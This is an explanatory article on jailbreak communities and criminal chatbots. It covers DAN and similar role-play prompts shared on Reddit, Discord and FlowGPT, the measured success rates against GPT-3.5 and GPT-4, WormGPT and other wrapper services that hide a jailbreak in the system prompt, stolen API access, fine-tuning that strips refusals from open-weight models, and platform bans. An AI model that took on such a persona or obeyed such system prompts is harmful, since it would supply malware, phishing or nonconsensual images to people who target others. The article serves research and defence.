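# Jailbreak communities and underground forums seeking AI systems without safety constraints

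## What jailbreaking is and who takes part

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. If a user asks for working malware, the model will usually refuse. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its developer means to prevent. The word is older than these chatbots. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, describes early iPhone owners who jailbroke their phones to change the background image or install pirated software. Jailbreaking is only one way to get an AI system that refuses nothing. People also pay for criminal chatbots, run uncensored models on their own machines, and use access that someone else has stolen or resold.

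### How a model comes to refuse

After its first stage of training, a model will continue almost any text, including a fraudster's email. It learns to refuse in a later stage. People compare the model's answers and mark the better ones, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred, which for harmful requests is a polite refusal. Developers also employ testers to attack the model, and use the failures to train it again. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023) lists both practices among the ways to prevent misuse, along with content filters. A filter is separate software that checks what the user types or what the model has written, and blocks what looks forbidden.

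Account monitoring covers a user's activity over time. One question about network scanning is weak evidence of misuse, but two hundred from one account, mixed with questions about a particular hospital, are stronger evidence. A refusal or a filter blocks a single answer, whereas monitoring can lead the company to close the account. The term "safeguards" includes the training, the filters and the monitoring.

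A model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another because it learns from examples to decline requests that resemble harmful ones, rather than following a list of banned subjects. A request in an unfamiliar form may resemble the innocent examples more than the harmful ones. The same training also rewards the model for following instructions, and *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the weakness to this tendency. Developers cannot simply make the model refuse whole subjects, since a toxicology student and a poisoner ask some of the same questions. A model can also respond differently to the same words on different occasions. When Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots that seemed built for crime in *Malla*, they made each request three times and counted one usable answer as enough.

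### Four routes to an AI that does not refuse

Jailbreaking a mainstream model costs the least money. It requires only a free account or an ordinary subscription, and prompts written in plain language. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and other people save time by copying a prompt. A successful jailbreak gives the user the full quality of the model, which may be a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time. But jailbreaks stop working as developers respond to them. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of cybercrime forums, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found that from late 2024 members had trouble finding methods at all, and that a method usually worked for a few days or a week. In the first half of 2026 the methods grew more elaborate. Users also have little privacy, because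 everything they type passes through the developer's computers and becomes part of an account's record.

A criminal chatbot is a chat service advertised to criminals as having no limits; the literature also calls such services "dark AI" or "Malla". Lin and colleagues found prices from $5 to $199 a month in 2023, and SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) gives $12.99 a month as the entry price of a newer service. Quality depends on the underlying model, which the seller has seldom built. ThreatDown, a company that sells security products, examined Kriminal and found that it mainly used xAI's Grok, with Anthropic's Claude for long documents and Meta's Llama as a further model. Sellers of this kind rent a mainstream model and put a jailbreak into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user writes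 anything. Customers need no skill because they pay the seller to keep the jailbreak working. Researchers at the security firm Unit 42, quoted by CyberScoop, contrast these subscriptions with the "often free, unreliable nature of simple jailbreaks". The seller's account hides the buyer's identity from the mainstream company, but every request passes through the seller, a stranger who does business with criminals.

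Running an uncensored model gives the most privacy. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run privately and change. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that somebody has changed, or released from the start, so that it rarely refuses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, point out that a cloud provider's refusal rules, terms of service and usage logs do not carry over to a downloaded copy, and that a fairly light round of extra training can weaken or remove the refusals. The user needs no account and leaves no record with a provider. The download is free, but the hardware costs money and setup takes some technical confidence. Zhang and colleagues stress that capable models now run on consumer devices, while the forum members studied by Hughes and colleagues describe offline models as slow,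 demanding to run and generally far worse than mainstream ones. Both accounts can be true because open-weight models range from ones small enough for a home computer to ones that need far more powerful hardware. Users who accept the lower quality get a model that the developer cannot patch once it is on their disk.

The remaining route is to use someone else's account. Sellers may offer a login or an API key, a secret code that lets software use a paid AI service at the key owner's expense. Using or reselling such access without permission is called LLMjacking. Stealing a key takes skill, but almost anyone can buy one. The buyer gets a frontier model at a discount or at the victim's expense, and any ban applies to someone else's account. The model's safeguards are still in place, so a buyer who wants forbidden material usually needs a jailbreak as well. Many buyers may only want cheap use.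 Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in accounts on the main chatbot platforms, partly among people who keep hitting their usage limits. They also saw more and more sellers in 2026 offering access to Claude that did not exist.

### What the participants want

*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) gives three reasons for writing jailbreaks: malice, security research and entertainment. The list is reasonable but leaves out some of the most ordinary reasons.

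Curiosity is the best-documented motive. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. They included professors, an artist, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) and a person who did inventory at a weed farm. Most attacked models because it was fun. They set each other games, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips. Status was also a motive, and one interviewee reported a post that 100,000 people had seen. Several were worried. One wanted to show that the head of OpenAI did not have his systems under control, and that they would "break down immediately" against a clever opponent. The researchers had picked people who posted their jailbreaks openly, and they concede that interviewees were unlikely to confess to crimes. The interviews are therefore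 good evidence of why hobbyists jailbreak models, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all jailbreakers are hobbyists.

Other people object to the safeguards in principle. They think a company has no business deciding what an adult may ask a machine, and every needless refusal of a medical or historical question strengthens their case. Others want sexual fiction or a romantic partner to talk to, and don't intend to show the result to anyone. There is some evidence of this demand on the forums that Hughes and colleagues read, where romance fraudsters complain that their potential victims now go to chatbots for romance and sex instead.

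Some people want to profit from crime, including malware, phishing emails and a lot of petty fraud. Some also profit from harassment by selling the means to do it. In 2023, one forum member offered to make nude pictures of "any girl" for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Some people want help with violence, including instructions for weapons.

The wording of a request is a poor guide to which of these people wrote it. Inie and colleagues' interviewees mentioned trying to get a methamphetamine recipe from a model as a game, and a bored programmer can send the same request as someone with a laboratory.

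One person can also have several aims. The seller of WormGPT, the best-known of the early criminal chatbots, told Krebs on Security (2023) that he began hunting for software flaws in 2013, mostly for the rewards that companies pay. He joined hacking forums in 2017 because his parents needed money, and by 2019 he had turned "blackhat", the hackers' word for criminal. He hoped WormGPT would be his way back to honest work. His sales channel carried the slogan "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" Because this was advertising, it proves little about his motives, but he evidently expected it to appeal to his customers.

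Much jailbreaking is lawful. Persuading a chatbot to write something rude breaks the company's terms of service but generally no criminal law, and AI companies pay professionals to jailbreak their systems. Legal liability depends more on what a person makes and does with it, so sending a fraudulent email is still fraud if a chatbot wrote it. Using stolen access is different because the person has committed a crime before entering a prompt.

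### The forum as a market

People trade criminal chatbots, jailbreaks and stolen accounts on underground forums, which are discussion sites where cybercrime is a main subject. Some are on the open web and anyone can join, while others are reachable only through an anonymity network such as Tor. They look like old-fashioned message boards, with sections and threads, and each has its specialities. Exploit, a prominent Russian-language forum, deals mainly in ready-made access to other people's computer networks, according to Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*.

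Buyers cannot sue and do not know the seller's name, so they rely on reputation, which they judge by the account's age, how much it has posted, and what earlier customers say. Newcomers try to build a reputation quickly. Hughes and colleagues found members using chatbots to write long beginner's explanations purely to gain standing, which irritated everyone else. Sellers of AI services often have short track records. When Lin and colleagues looked at eleven vendors in 2023, WormGPT's account dated from January 2021, but most of the others were created after February 2023 and seemed to exist mainly to promote the product.

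Lin and colleagues collected 25 adverts, averaging about 217 words. A typical one gave the chatbot's name, its price, what it could write, contact details and screenshots of it answering a criminal request. Sellers undercut each other, and one claimed a lower price and better performance than WormGPT. Two services cost ten "bytes", the forum's own token. Many sellers also give free samples, known on forums as "voucher copies", so that recipients will vouch for the product. Lin and colleagues got two of their nine test chatbots that way. Paubox's *Criminal AI services now sell phishing tools for $8*, which relays another outlet's report, describes a 2026 service that gives customers fifty free questions before they pay.

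Members often cheat each other. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised access by email as soon as the cryptocurrency arrived, but never received any of them. A fourth seller got scared and cancelled the sale when they asked what his chatbot could do. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes a similar experience with FraudGPT. The seller asked researchers at Cisco, the network company, for cryptocurrency in exchange for a way past the product's login page, but he turned out to have no working product, as other victims confirmed. In Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, a Sophos researcher says the favourite targets are beginners who rely on hacking scripts that other people wrote. These buyers are the least able to tell a good product from a bad one.

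An advert is therefore weak evidence of what a product does, even when the product exists. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a chatbot that Sophos noticed on Exploit in August 2026. The seller's account was four months old and had 21 posts. The seller offered three subscriptions at $35 to $75 a month, while the product's website listed three under other names at $22 to $47.14. The seller also claimed that the chatbot used a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this and guessed, with low confidence, that it ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that researchers at the security firm Cato Networks concluded that a "WormGPT" on sale on another forum in 2025 ran on Grok.

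Sophos researchers asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer, and it produced code, which they did not run. The test confirmed that the service does not refuse such requests, as the seller promised, but not that its output is useful. Screenshots in adverts don't show this either, and the seller chooses them. Customer reviews are not much more reliable. Lin and colleagues found no complaints of fraud on the pages where the chatbots were sold, but they found several elsewhere on the forums, about WormGPT, FraudGPT and two others.

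Often the only outsiders who have tried to buy these products are security companies, which sell defences against them. Hughes and colleagues warn that such companies have clear incentives to present a small experiment as a major phenomenon. But Cisco exposed the FraudGPT seller, and Sophos doubted the proprietary model. A security company has little to gain from telling customers that a frightening product is a swindle or a relabelled copy, so such findings deserve more trust than the same companies' estimates of how dangerous the market has become.

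## Prompt sharing on Reddit, Discord and public websites

People share jailbreaks for free on ordinary websites, while sellers on underground forums charge for them. The best-known free jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which ChatGPT users began sharing within weeks of the chatbot's release in November 2022. Anyone could use it by pasting in a paragraph that told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, who was free of OpenAI's rules, and then asking DAN the real question. Some versions made this a game in which DAN started with a number of points and lost a few each time it refused.

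### The first year of sharing

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat groups that people join through an invitation link), three websites that collect prompts, and two existing datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 (about 9%) were jailbreaks, with 509 from the websites, 469 from Discord, 425 from Reddit and two from the datasets. The researchers identified jailbreaks mainly by the posters' own labels, such as a "Jailbreak" tag. As a check, three people sorted a random sample of 400 prompts into jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, and they agreed with each other almost every time.

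The average jailbreak was 555 tokens (word fragments) long, or roughly 400 words, about 50% longer than an ordinary prompt. Most resembled role-playing game prompts in subject and style. This makes filters harder to design, because many users ask a chatbot to play a pirate or a dungeon master without trying to bypass any restrictions.

The 131 "jailbreak communities" in Shen and colleagues' paper are clusters of similar texts, which people had posted in only twelve places. Shen and colleagues compared every jailbreak with every other by counting how many characters would have to change to turn one into the other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough, then ran a standard algorithm that finds tightly linked groups in a network. Computer scientists call this "community detection", whatever the network consists of. The number of communities is the paper's most repeated figure and the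 easiest to misread. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), for instance, refers to "131 jailbreak communities over platforms such as Reddit and Discord", which sounds like 131 groups of people.

About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the large ones, which include DAN and its descendants, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suspect that people copy and alter the prompts that work and forget the others. This can explain only part of the difference, because the 129 prompts they tested from small clusters worked nearly as well as the famous ones.

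The 1,405 jailbreaks came from 803 user accounts, of which 632 (78.7%) shared a jailbreak only once. Shen and colleagues consider most of them amateurs. Comments on these users' posts were often about whether the prompt worked at all. Another 28 accounts refined their jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each, so under 4% of the accounts were responsible for roughly 250 prompts, nearly a fifth of the total. The busiest, a Discord account, posted 36 jailbreaks on three servers between February and October 2023. Its owner joined discussions of strategy and soon adapted the prompts to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. There may have been somewhat more than 28 persistent users, since someone who opened a new account for each post would be counted as several one-time users.

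### From chat groups to prompt websites

The earliest DAN prompt in the collection was posted to a subreddit for all kinds of ChatGPT prompts on 8 January 2023. About a month later, variants were appearing on other subreddits and on Discord. Jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt websites an average of 23 days later.

Alex Albert ran a website called Jailbreak Chat. According to Fortune (2023), he gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added his own, while visitors submitted more and voted on how well each one worked. His newsletter had several thousand followers by April 2023. The site received no updates after May, when it had 79 jailbreaks.

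Larger and more general websites replaced Reddit and Discord as the main source of jailbreaks. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord had supplied at least 62% of the jailbreaks in any month, and sometimes all of them. From September, the websites supplied more than 75%. The largest was FlowGPT, where users share all kinds of tagged prompts. Shen and colleagues found 405 jailbreaks there. Some users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model so that visitors could start chatting immediately, and Reddit and Discord became places to advertise these packages. Sellers of criminal chatbots do much the same, but FlowGPT was open to everyone. FlowGPT's security team began an investigation after the researchers reported their findings.

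Some Discord users tried to keep their jailbreaks off public platforms. One large cluster of prompts, which Shen and colleagues named "Anarchy" for the amoral answers the prompts asked for, began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. The delay seems to have been deliberate, because the researchers found Discord comments explicitly asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Even these servers were ones a researcher could find through a public directory and join. The data would not include groups that hide better, so it probably understates how much people keep to themselves.

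### What the models would answer

Shen and colleagues then tested how well the jailbreaks worked. They chose 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, leaving out child sexual abuse, and had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each. They combined every question with 55 jailbreaks, five from each of 11 large clusters, and made each request five times, for a total of 107,250 requests. They counted an attempt as successful if the model answered the question with specifics, and as a failure if, for example, it only explained what a botnet is when the question was how to build one. An answer could count as a success and still be wrong.

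The six models were GPT-3.5 (which then powered the free version of ChatGPT), GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and the smaller open-weight models ChatGLM, Vicuna and Dolly. The table shows some of Shen and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5.

| Subject of the questions | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with a jailbreak (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1% | 63% |
| Illegal activity | 5% | 52% |
| Malware | 9% | 64% |
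| Physical harm | 11% | 60% |
| Health advice | 60% | 62% |
| Pornography | 77% | 84% |
| Political lobbying | 97% | 90% |
| All 13 subjects | 41% | 69% |

The best prompts were much more effective than the average. On every subject, at least one jailbreak got GPT-3.5 to answer more than 99% of the time, and GPT-4 was no more resistant. Five prompts had attack success rates above 95% on both models, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Most of these jailbreaks targeted ChatGPT, but the strongest also succeeded at least 91% of the time on each of the other four models. Dolly answered 86% of the forbidden questions even without a jailbreak.

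Shen and colleagues ran the test on the March, June and November 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The average success rate of the well-known jailbreaks was 69% in March and 67% in June, but only 10% in November. When the researchers attached some of the failed jailbreaks to a harmless question, such as what one plus one is, the November model still refused. It apparently recognised the jailbreaks themselves, whatever the question. Small changes of wording weakened this defence, raising the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%.

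Three prompts from the small clusters, two of them from Discord, still worked more than 80% of the time on the November model. Three prompts are far too few to prove that secrecy kept them working, but the result is what one would expect if OpenAI mostly blocked widely copied prompts.

All six models are now obsolete, and these success rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. Since late 2024, jailbreaks on the underground forums that Hughes and colleagues read have usually lasted only days, so the 240-day figure reflects an earlier period.

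### What the users wanted

Averaged over the six models, political lobbying was the "most vulnerable" subject, followed by legal opinions and pornography. This ranking measures what the models would answer if asked, not what jailbreakers wanted from them. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the lobbying questions without a jailbreak and slightly fewer with one. OpenAI's policy prohibited this use, but the model had evidently not learned to refuse it. GPT-4 wrote the questions from the text of the policy, and jailbreakers had no part in choosing them.

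The jailbreaks themselves give some hints about what people wanted them for. Two of the large clusters first appeared after May 2023. The characteristic words of one include "explicit", and those of the other include "rpg" and "player". In one test, the researchers attached a jailbreak from a late cluster to a request for campaign emails, and the model declined because its sole purpose was "satisfying men's desires". Sexual role-play was clearly among the intended uses, though the keywords don't show what share of use it made up.

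Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed British adults in June and July 2024. They screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 people, about a third of whom used a chatbot at least once a week, and analysed answers from 906 of these regular users. Because people may jailbreak a chatbot without knowing the word, they asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a request and, if so, whether the person had tried to get the answer anyway. Just over a quarter of the 906 had tried, 114 of them once and 117 several times. If the sample is sound, that is roughly one in ten British adults.

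Their reasons were testing the chatbot's limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and getting particular information (120), and some people gave more than one. One person was writing a book with a chatbot that would not describe a gory scene. Another knew that the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would be a fairer name for most of this than "jailbreaking". The definition of jailbreaking is loose, since it covers a user who merely rephrases a question. People who wanted help with a crime also had good reason not to say so, even anonymously. But the survey does reach people who never post a jailbreak anywhere, and they far outnumber the 803 accounts on Reddit, Discord and the prompt websites.

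Chat records suggest that most attempts are unsophisticated. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) draws on more than two million conversations from six public datasets, some from public hacking events at the DEF CON security conference and others from general chatbot users. The researchers calculated a dozen measures of complexity on a sample of about 104,000 conversations, such as vocabulary variety and how far software could compress the text. Jailbreak attempts were scarcely more complex than normal chats and did not become more complex over time. Successful ones were a little longer, which fits what Shen and colleagues found.

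The way Creo and colleagues identified jailbreaks has a serious problem, however. They used software that scores text for toxicity, and counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's words and the model's reply scored above a threshold. This method would miss a polite request for working malware, but would count a user who swore at a chatbot and got sworn at in return. Their results therefore describe abusive and offensive exchanges better than attempts to get forbidden information.

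The enthusiasts who invent jailbreaks are a much smaller group. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues estimated that at most a dozen were then active on Twitter. They swapped ideas in group chats and compared it to improvised comedy, with everyone playing variations on the same joke. They were careful to credit each other, and one stressed that most of the examples in a popular blog post were other people's. Only two of the 28 interviewees called the activity jailbreaking. Others preferred "alchemy" or "spellcasting".

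People who jailbreak chatbots often had goals other than getting the forbidden answer. One interviewee wanted a fight scene between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and the Marvel superhero Drax, but got a story in which the two sat in the woods, discussed their feelings and hugged, which he liked better. Another hoped that somebody would hire him to jailbreak chatbots for a living. One saw little harm in a private chatbot saying something rude if only the person who provoked it sees the reply ("who cares, right?"), but he worried that a troll could use a chatbot that posts in public to insult other people.

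Inie and colleagues conclude that the activity is "non-malicious", partly because they defined it that way. They called it "red teaming", a security term for friendly attacks that expose weaknesses, and treated the absence of malice as part of its meaning. The study would therefore exclude someone who used the same prompts to defraud people, even if that person was in the same group chats.

### The argument over publishing

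The most prominent public jailbreaker is an anonymous person who posts on X as Pliny the Prompter or Pliny the Liberator. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and Pliny had posted a jailbreak for it by 2:29 p.m. Pacific time that day. According to VentureBeat, which interviewed Pliny, anyone could paste the text into ChatGPT and get past its restrictions until OpenAI patched it.

Pliny's reasons include a dislike of being told what one can't do and the pleasure of taking on well-funded researchers, according to Global Village Space's summary of the interview. Other reasons are more political. Pliny thinks that filters are futile, that the public should know what the models can really do, that information should be free, and that putting AI systems in "chains" risks making them and humans adversaries. The summary also says that AI companies had contacted Pliny and were impressed, but that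 no government had been in touch.

The point about public knowledge is the strongest of these. A company has an interest in describing its safeguards as solid, but a working jailbreak on release day shows that they can be bypassed. Developers benefit too. Inie and colleagues note that in the early months the companies badly needed people who could find these flaws, and that the collections a few enthusiasts posted became a resource for them. Even a professional team went to Twitter to see what users were trying.

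A jailbreaker can show publicly that a safeguard fails without telling everyone how to defeat it. They can post a screenshot of the output and report the prompt privately to the company, as is common with software flaws. Some developers now pay for such reports. The usual objection is that companies ignore private warnings, and Shen and colleagues' experience gives it some support. They reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but only LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper. They then released their whole collection of jailbreaks for other researchers to use, so academics publish jailbreaks too.

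Creo and colleagues make the most detailed case against publishing jailbreaks. They argue that developers can realistically hope to stay ahead of ordinary users if those users show only modest ingenuity, but that researchers could upset this balance by devising far more sophisticated attacks, which laypeople would only have to copy. Their warning is about academic papers, but it applies equally to a gifted amateur with a large following. Hardly any of the people who used DAN, for example, could have invented it. Sellers of criminal chatbots can also copy free prompts and charge for them. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees heard an early objection of this kind from a reader, who told him that by publicising jailbreaks he was "making it like a new passion".

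The case for publishing a jailbreak depends largely on whether publication shortens its life enough to make up for the extra people who use it. The evidence from 2023 is mixed. OpenAI eventually blocked most of the widely shared prompts, while a few obscure ones survived, but one of the most effective jailbreaks stayed public for eight months. Publication makes more sense when a developer responds within hours, provided it can fix the fault and the answers people get in the meantime aren't dangerous. Rude jokes easily meet that last condition, but help with malware or weapons doesn't, because people still have the instructions after a patch.

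The possible consequences of a single jailbreak have also grown. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reports that one jailbreak technique prompted the US government to impose export controls. Anthropic brought Fable 5 and Mythos 5 back with a new filter in Fable 5, which it says blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases.

### Bans and new rules since 2025

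The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. By December 2025 it had more than 229,000, and then Reddit banned it. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported that the ban came without warning and visitors found only a notice citing Rule 8, which forbids interfering with normal use of Reddit. Some users guessed that Reddit was protecting its deals to supply data to AI companies.

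Another possible reason for the ban emerged a few days later. WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* (2025) described members exchanging ways to make mainstream chatbots undress women in photographs. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked for her to be shown in a bikini, and another replied with a fake (The Star, 2025). Reddit removed the request and the fake after WIRED pointed them out, and a spokesperson said that the site's rules prohibit "nonconsensual intimate media, including the behavior in question". Reddit gave Rule 8 as the ground for banning the group. The images may have contributed to the decision, but the company did not say that they had.

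Many of the group's 229,000 members had presumably come out of curiosity or to get a story past a filter. Some used the same threads, and much the same methods, to humiliate a stranger. Reddit could remove individual posts or close the whole group, but it had no practical way to sort members by motive.

X changed its terms of service at about the same time. Pliny noticed that the new terms, in force from 15 January 2026, forbade jailbreaking and "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) when the aim is to override safety controls. Users who break the rule can lose their accounts. Pliny publishes on X, where users also have access to Grok, so the rule protects a product as well as the public. PiunikaWeb adds that GitHub, the main website for sharing code, has been taking down collections of jailbreaks, and describes "what looks like a coordinated effort" by the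 big platforms. The companies need not have consulted each other, although the timing is suggestive. Reddit acted under an old rule about its own site, and X rewrote a contract that covers many other things.

On the day of the ban, PiunikaWeb reported that former members were already filling up Discord servers, while others moved their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single company can delete them. It was too early to tell how many of the 229,000 members would follow. Those who did were returning to the kind of place where, in 2023, people had asked each other to keep good prompts quiet. Shen and colleagues could assemble their collection because so much of the sharing was public, and developers could read the same posts. A ban makes jailbreaks harder for casual visitors to find, but it may leave developers with less warning of the ones still in use.

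## WormGPT and the criminal chatbots sold after it

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, a member of Hack Forums announced that he was developing a chatbot called WormGPT. Hack Forums is a large English-language underground forum with a reputation for attracting beginners. The developer described WormGPT as an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff", and promised fast replies, answers of any length, privacy and no censorship. Sales began in June. A subscription cost €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation €5,000, according to *Hype vs. Reality*, a report by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro.

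WormGPT ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model from 2021. With six billion parameters it was small even in 2023, but it dated from before developers routinely trained models to refuse harmful requests, so there were few safeguards to remove. WormGPT's developer said he had trained it further on a large collection of text. SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026), an article by a company that sells threat monitoring, describes a forum thread in which he told a prospective buyer that the text came from several sources and was mostly about malware. That claim rests on his word, but Sancho and Ciancaglini think WormGPT was probably the only product on Hack Forums with a custom model.

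### Publicity and closure

WormGPT's developer built it from a free model that was two years old. The security company SlashNext tested it in July 2023. Its researcher asked for an email that would pressure an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". Some readers of Krebs on Security, which reproduced the email, disagreed, and one compared it to a letter from a Nigerian prince. SOCRadar counted more than a hundred outlets that covered WormGPT. PC Gamer's *'ChatGPT's evil twin' WormGPT is devoid of morals* quotes a commentator who thought criminals now wanted to "drive this technology forward".

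He soon began adding restrictions. He told Krebs that WormGPT no longer discussed murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child sexual abuse, ransomware or financial crime, and that he was working on blocking fake-invoice emails too. In late July, however, he was still telling a forum member that WormGPT could write malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

On 8 August 2023 he closed the project and blamed the press. Sophos found that some forum users were sorry to see it close, one complained that his licence had stopped working, and others alleged that the project had been a scam.

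Hughes and colleagues reproduce what appears to be the farewell statement. They altered their quotations and removed product names to protect forum members, so their version refers only to a "CybercrimeAI". The statement's writers complain about the media and concede that their product was merely an unrestricted ChatGPT. They add that anyone could do as well or better with a well-known jailbreak or with GPT-J 6B, the model they had used.

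The statement almost certainly came from WormGPT's developers. Its key sentences match the notice that closed WormGPT, as quoted by Sophos, almost word for word. GPT-J 6B is also the model the developer named to Krebs. But Hughes and colleagues place the statement in the second quarter of 2024, at least seven months after WormGPT closed, so either that date is wrong or somebody reposted the text.

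The developer had already told Krebs, while he was still selling subscriptions, that WormGPT was no different from "any other uncensored AI" or a jailbroken ChatGPT, apart from its large dataset. He had less reason to belittle the product then than when he was closing the business under pressure.

He also said that about 200 customers had paid. Lin and colleagues traced two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used and found 84 payments, totaling $28,325, between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They call this revenue "staggering". It is good money for one young programmer, but he told Krebs that others had done about two-thirds of the work, and they may have wanted a share of the money.

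The 27 Bitcoin payments averaged almost $1,000 each, while the 57 in Ethereum's currency averaged $27, well below the price of a month's subscription. The last payment arrived five weeks after the closure, and WormGPT's shop page was still online in June 2024. Lin and colleagues paid for access and never received it, so somebody was probably still collecting money for a product that no longer existed.

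### What a seller has to build

A seller can imitate WormGPT without training a model. He needs access to an existing model, a system prompt, a chat interface and a way to take payment. He can run an open-weight model on rented computers or use a mainstream model through an API key, which may be stolen. The interface can be a bot on the messaging app Telegram, so he does not need to build a website. His software sends each customer's question to the model with the system prompt, then passes back the answer. The system prompt typically gives the model a new name and a villainous character, and tells it that the usual rules do not apply.

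Programmers call such a product a wrapper. Many legitimate businesses also sell wrappers, such as chatbots that answer questions about an airline's baggage rules. Both kinds cost little to make, which helps explain how quickly WormGPT's competitors appeared.

In late July 2023, a single Telegram channel advertised FraudGPT, DarkBARD and DarkBERT for between $90 and $110 a month, and DarkGPT for a one-off $200. The person who ran the channel claimed more than 3,000 successful users, but removed all the offers in August. Sancho and Ciancaglini doubt that any of the four was a new model, because even WormGPT's team had needed months to adapt one, and someone would have had to pay to adapt four at once. They found no evidence that the products worked, only promotional material and demonstration videos. They suspect the sellers were passing questions to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen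 accounts.

Evil-GPT appeared on another forum the day after WormGPT closed. The seller called it an alternative to WormGPT and charged $10. One user who said he had tried it reported that it needed an OpenAI key, which suggested it was a wrapper. Lin and colleagues examined the source code and confirmed that it was. Evil-GPT sent questions, without any jailbreak, to Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that Lin and colleagues class as uncensored.

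A wrapper can still be worth paying for if it saves the buyer time and reduces their risk, even though the model's answers are no better than anyone else could get. A forum member pointed out that $10 would be a bargain if Evil-GPT came with a key not linked to the buyer, an up-to-date jailbreak and a connection that hid the buyer's location.

### How well the 2023 chatbots worked

Of the 212 criminal AI services that Lin and colleagues are often said to have found, only 14 were products for sale. They found those 14 by searching 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums. The other 198 were free chatbots that users had built on two similar websites, FlowGPT and Poe. Lin and colleagues searched both sites for words from the criminal adverts, then kept the chatbots that produced usable malware or phishing material.

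The researchers identified eight underlying models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 from OpenAI, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the open-weight models Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 free chatbots. They identified some products' models by reading the code or watching the data that passed between the chatbot and its server. For three others, they trained software to recognise each model's style of answer, and it was right about 87% of the time in tests.

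They also recovered 182 jailbreaks, which closely resembled the ones that enthusiasts shared for free. EscapeGPT, which cost $64.98 a month, used one much like a prompt available for free on Jailbreak Chat.

The researchers obtained nine of the 14 commercial products and tested them with 31 requests from the sellers' adverts, making each request three times. Malicious code passed if it compiled (a computer could turn it into a program) and no scanner on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, flagged it. A phishing email had to be readable and get past a spam filter. A phishing site had to open in a browser without VirusTotal flagging it. The table gives the share of answers that passed every check.

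| Chatbot | Price in 2023 | Malicious code | Phishing email | Phishing site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 63% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 13% | 0% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 19% | 0% | 13% |
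| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |

The more expensive products were not reliably better. BadGPT, the most expensive monthly subscription in the test, did worse than Evil-GPT in the first two categories and no better in the third. The figures for emails and sites are rough, because each is based on about 15 answers. They also probably overstate how well the products work, since the requests came from the sellers' adverts, and a seller presumably advertises what his chatbot does well.

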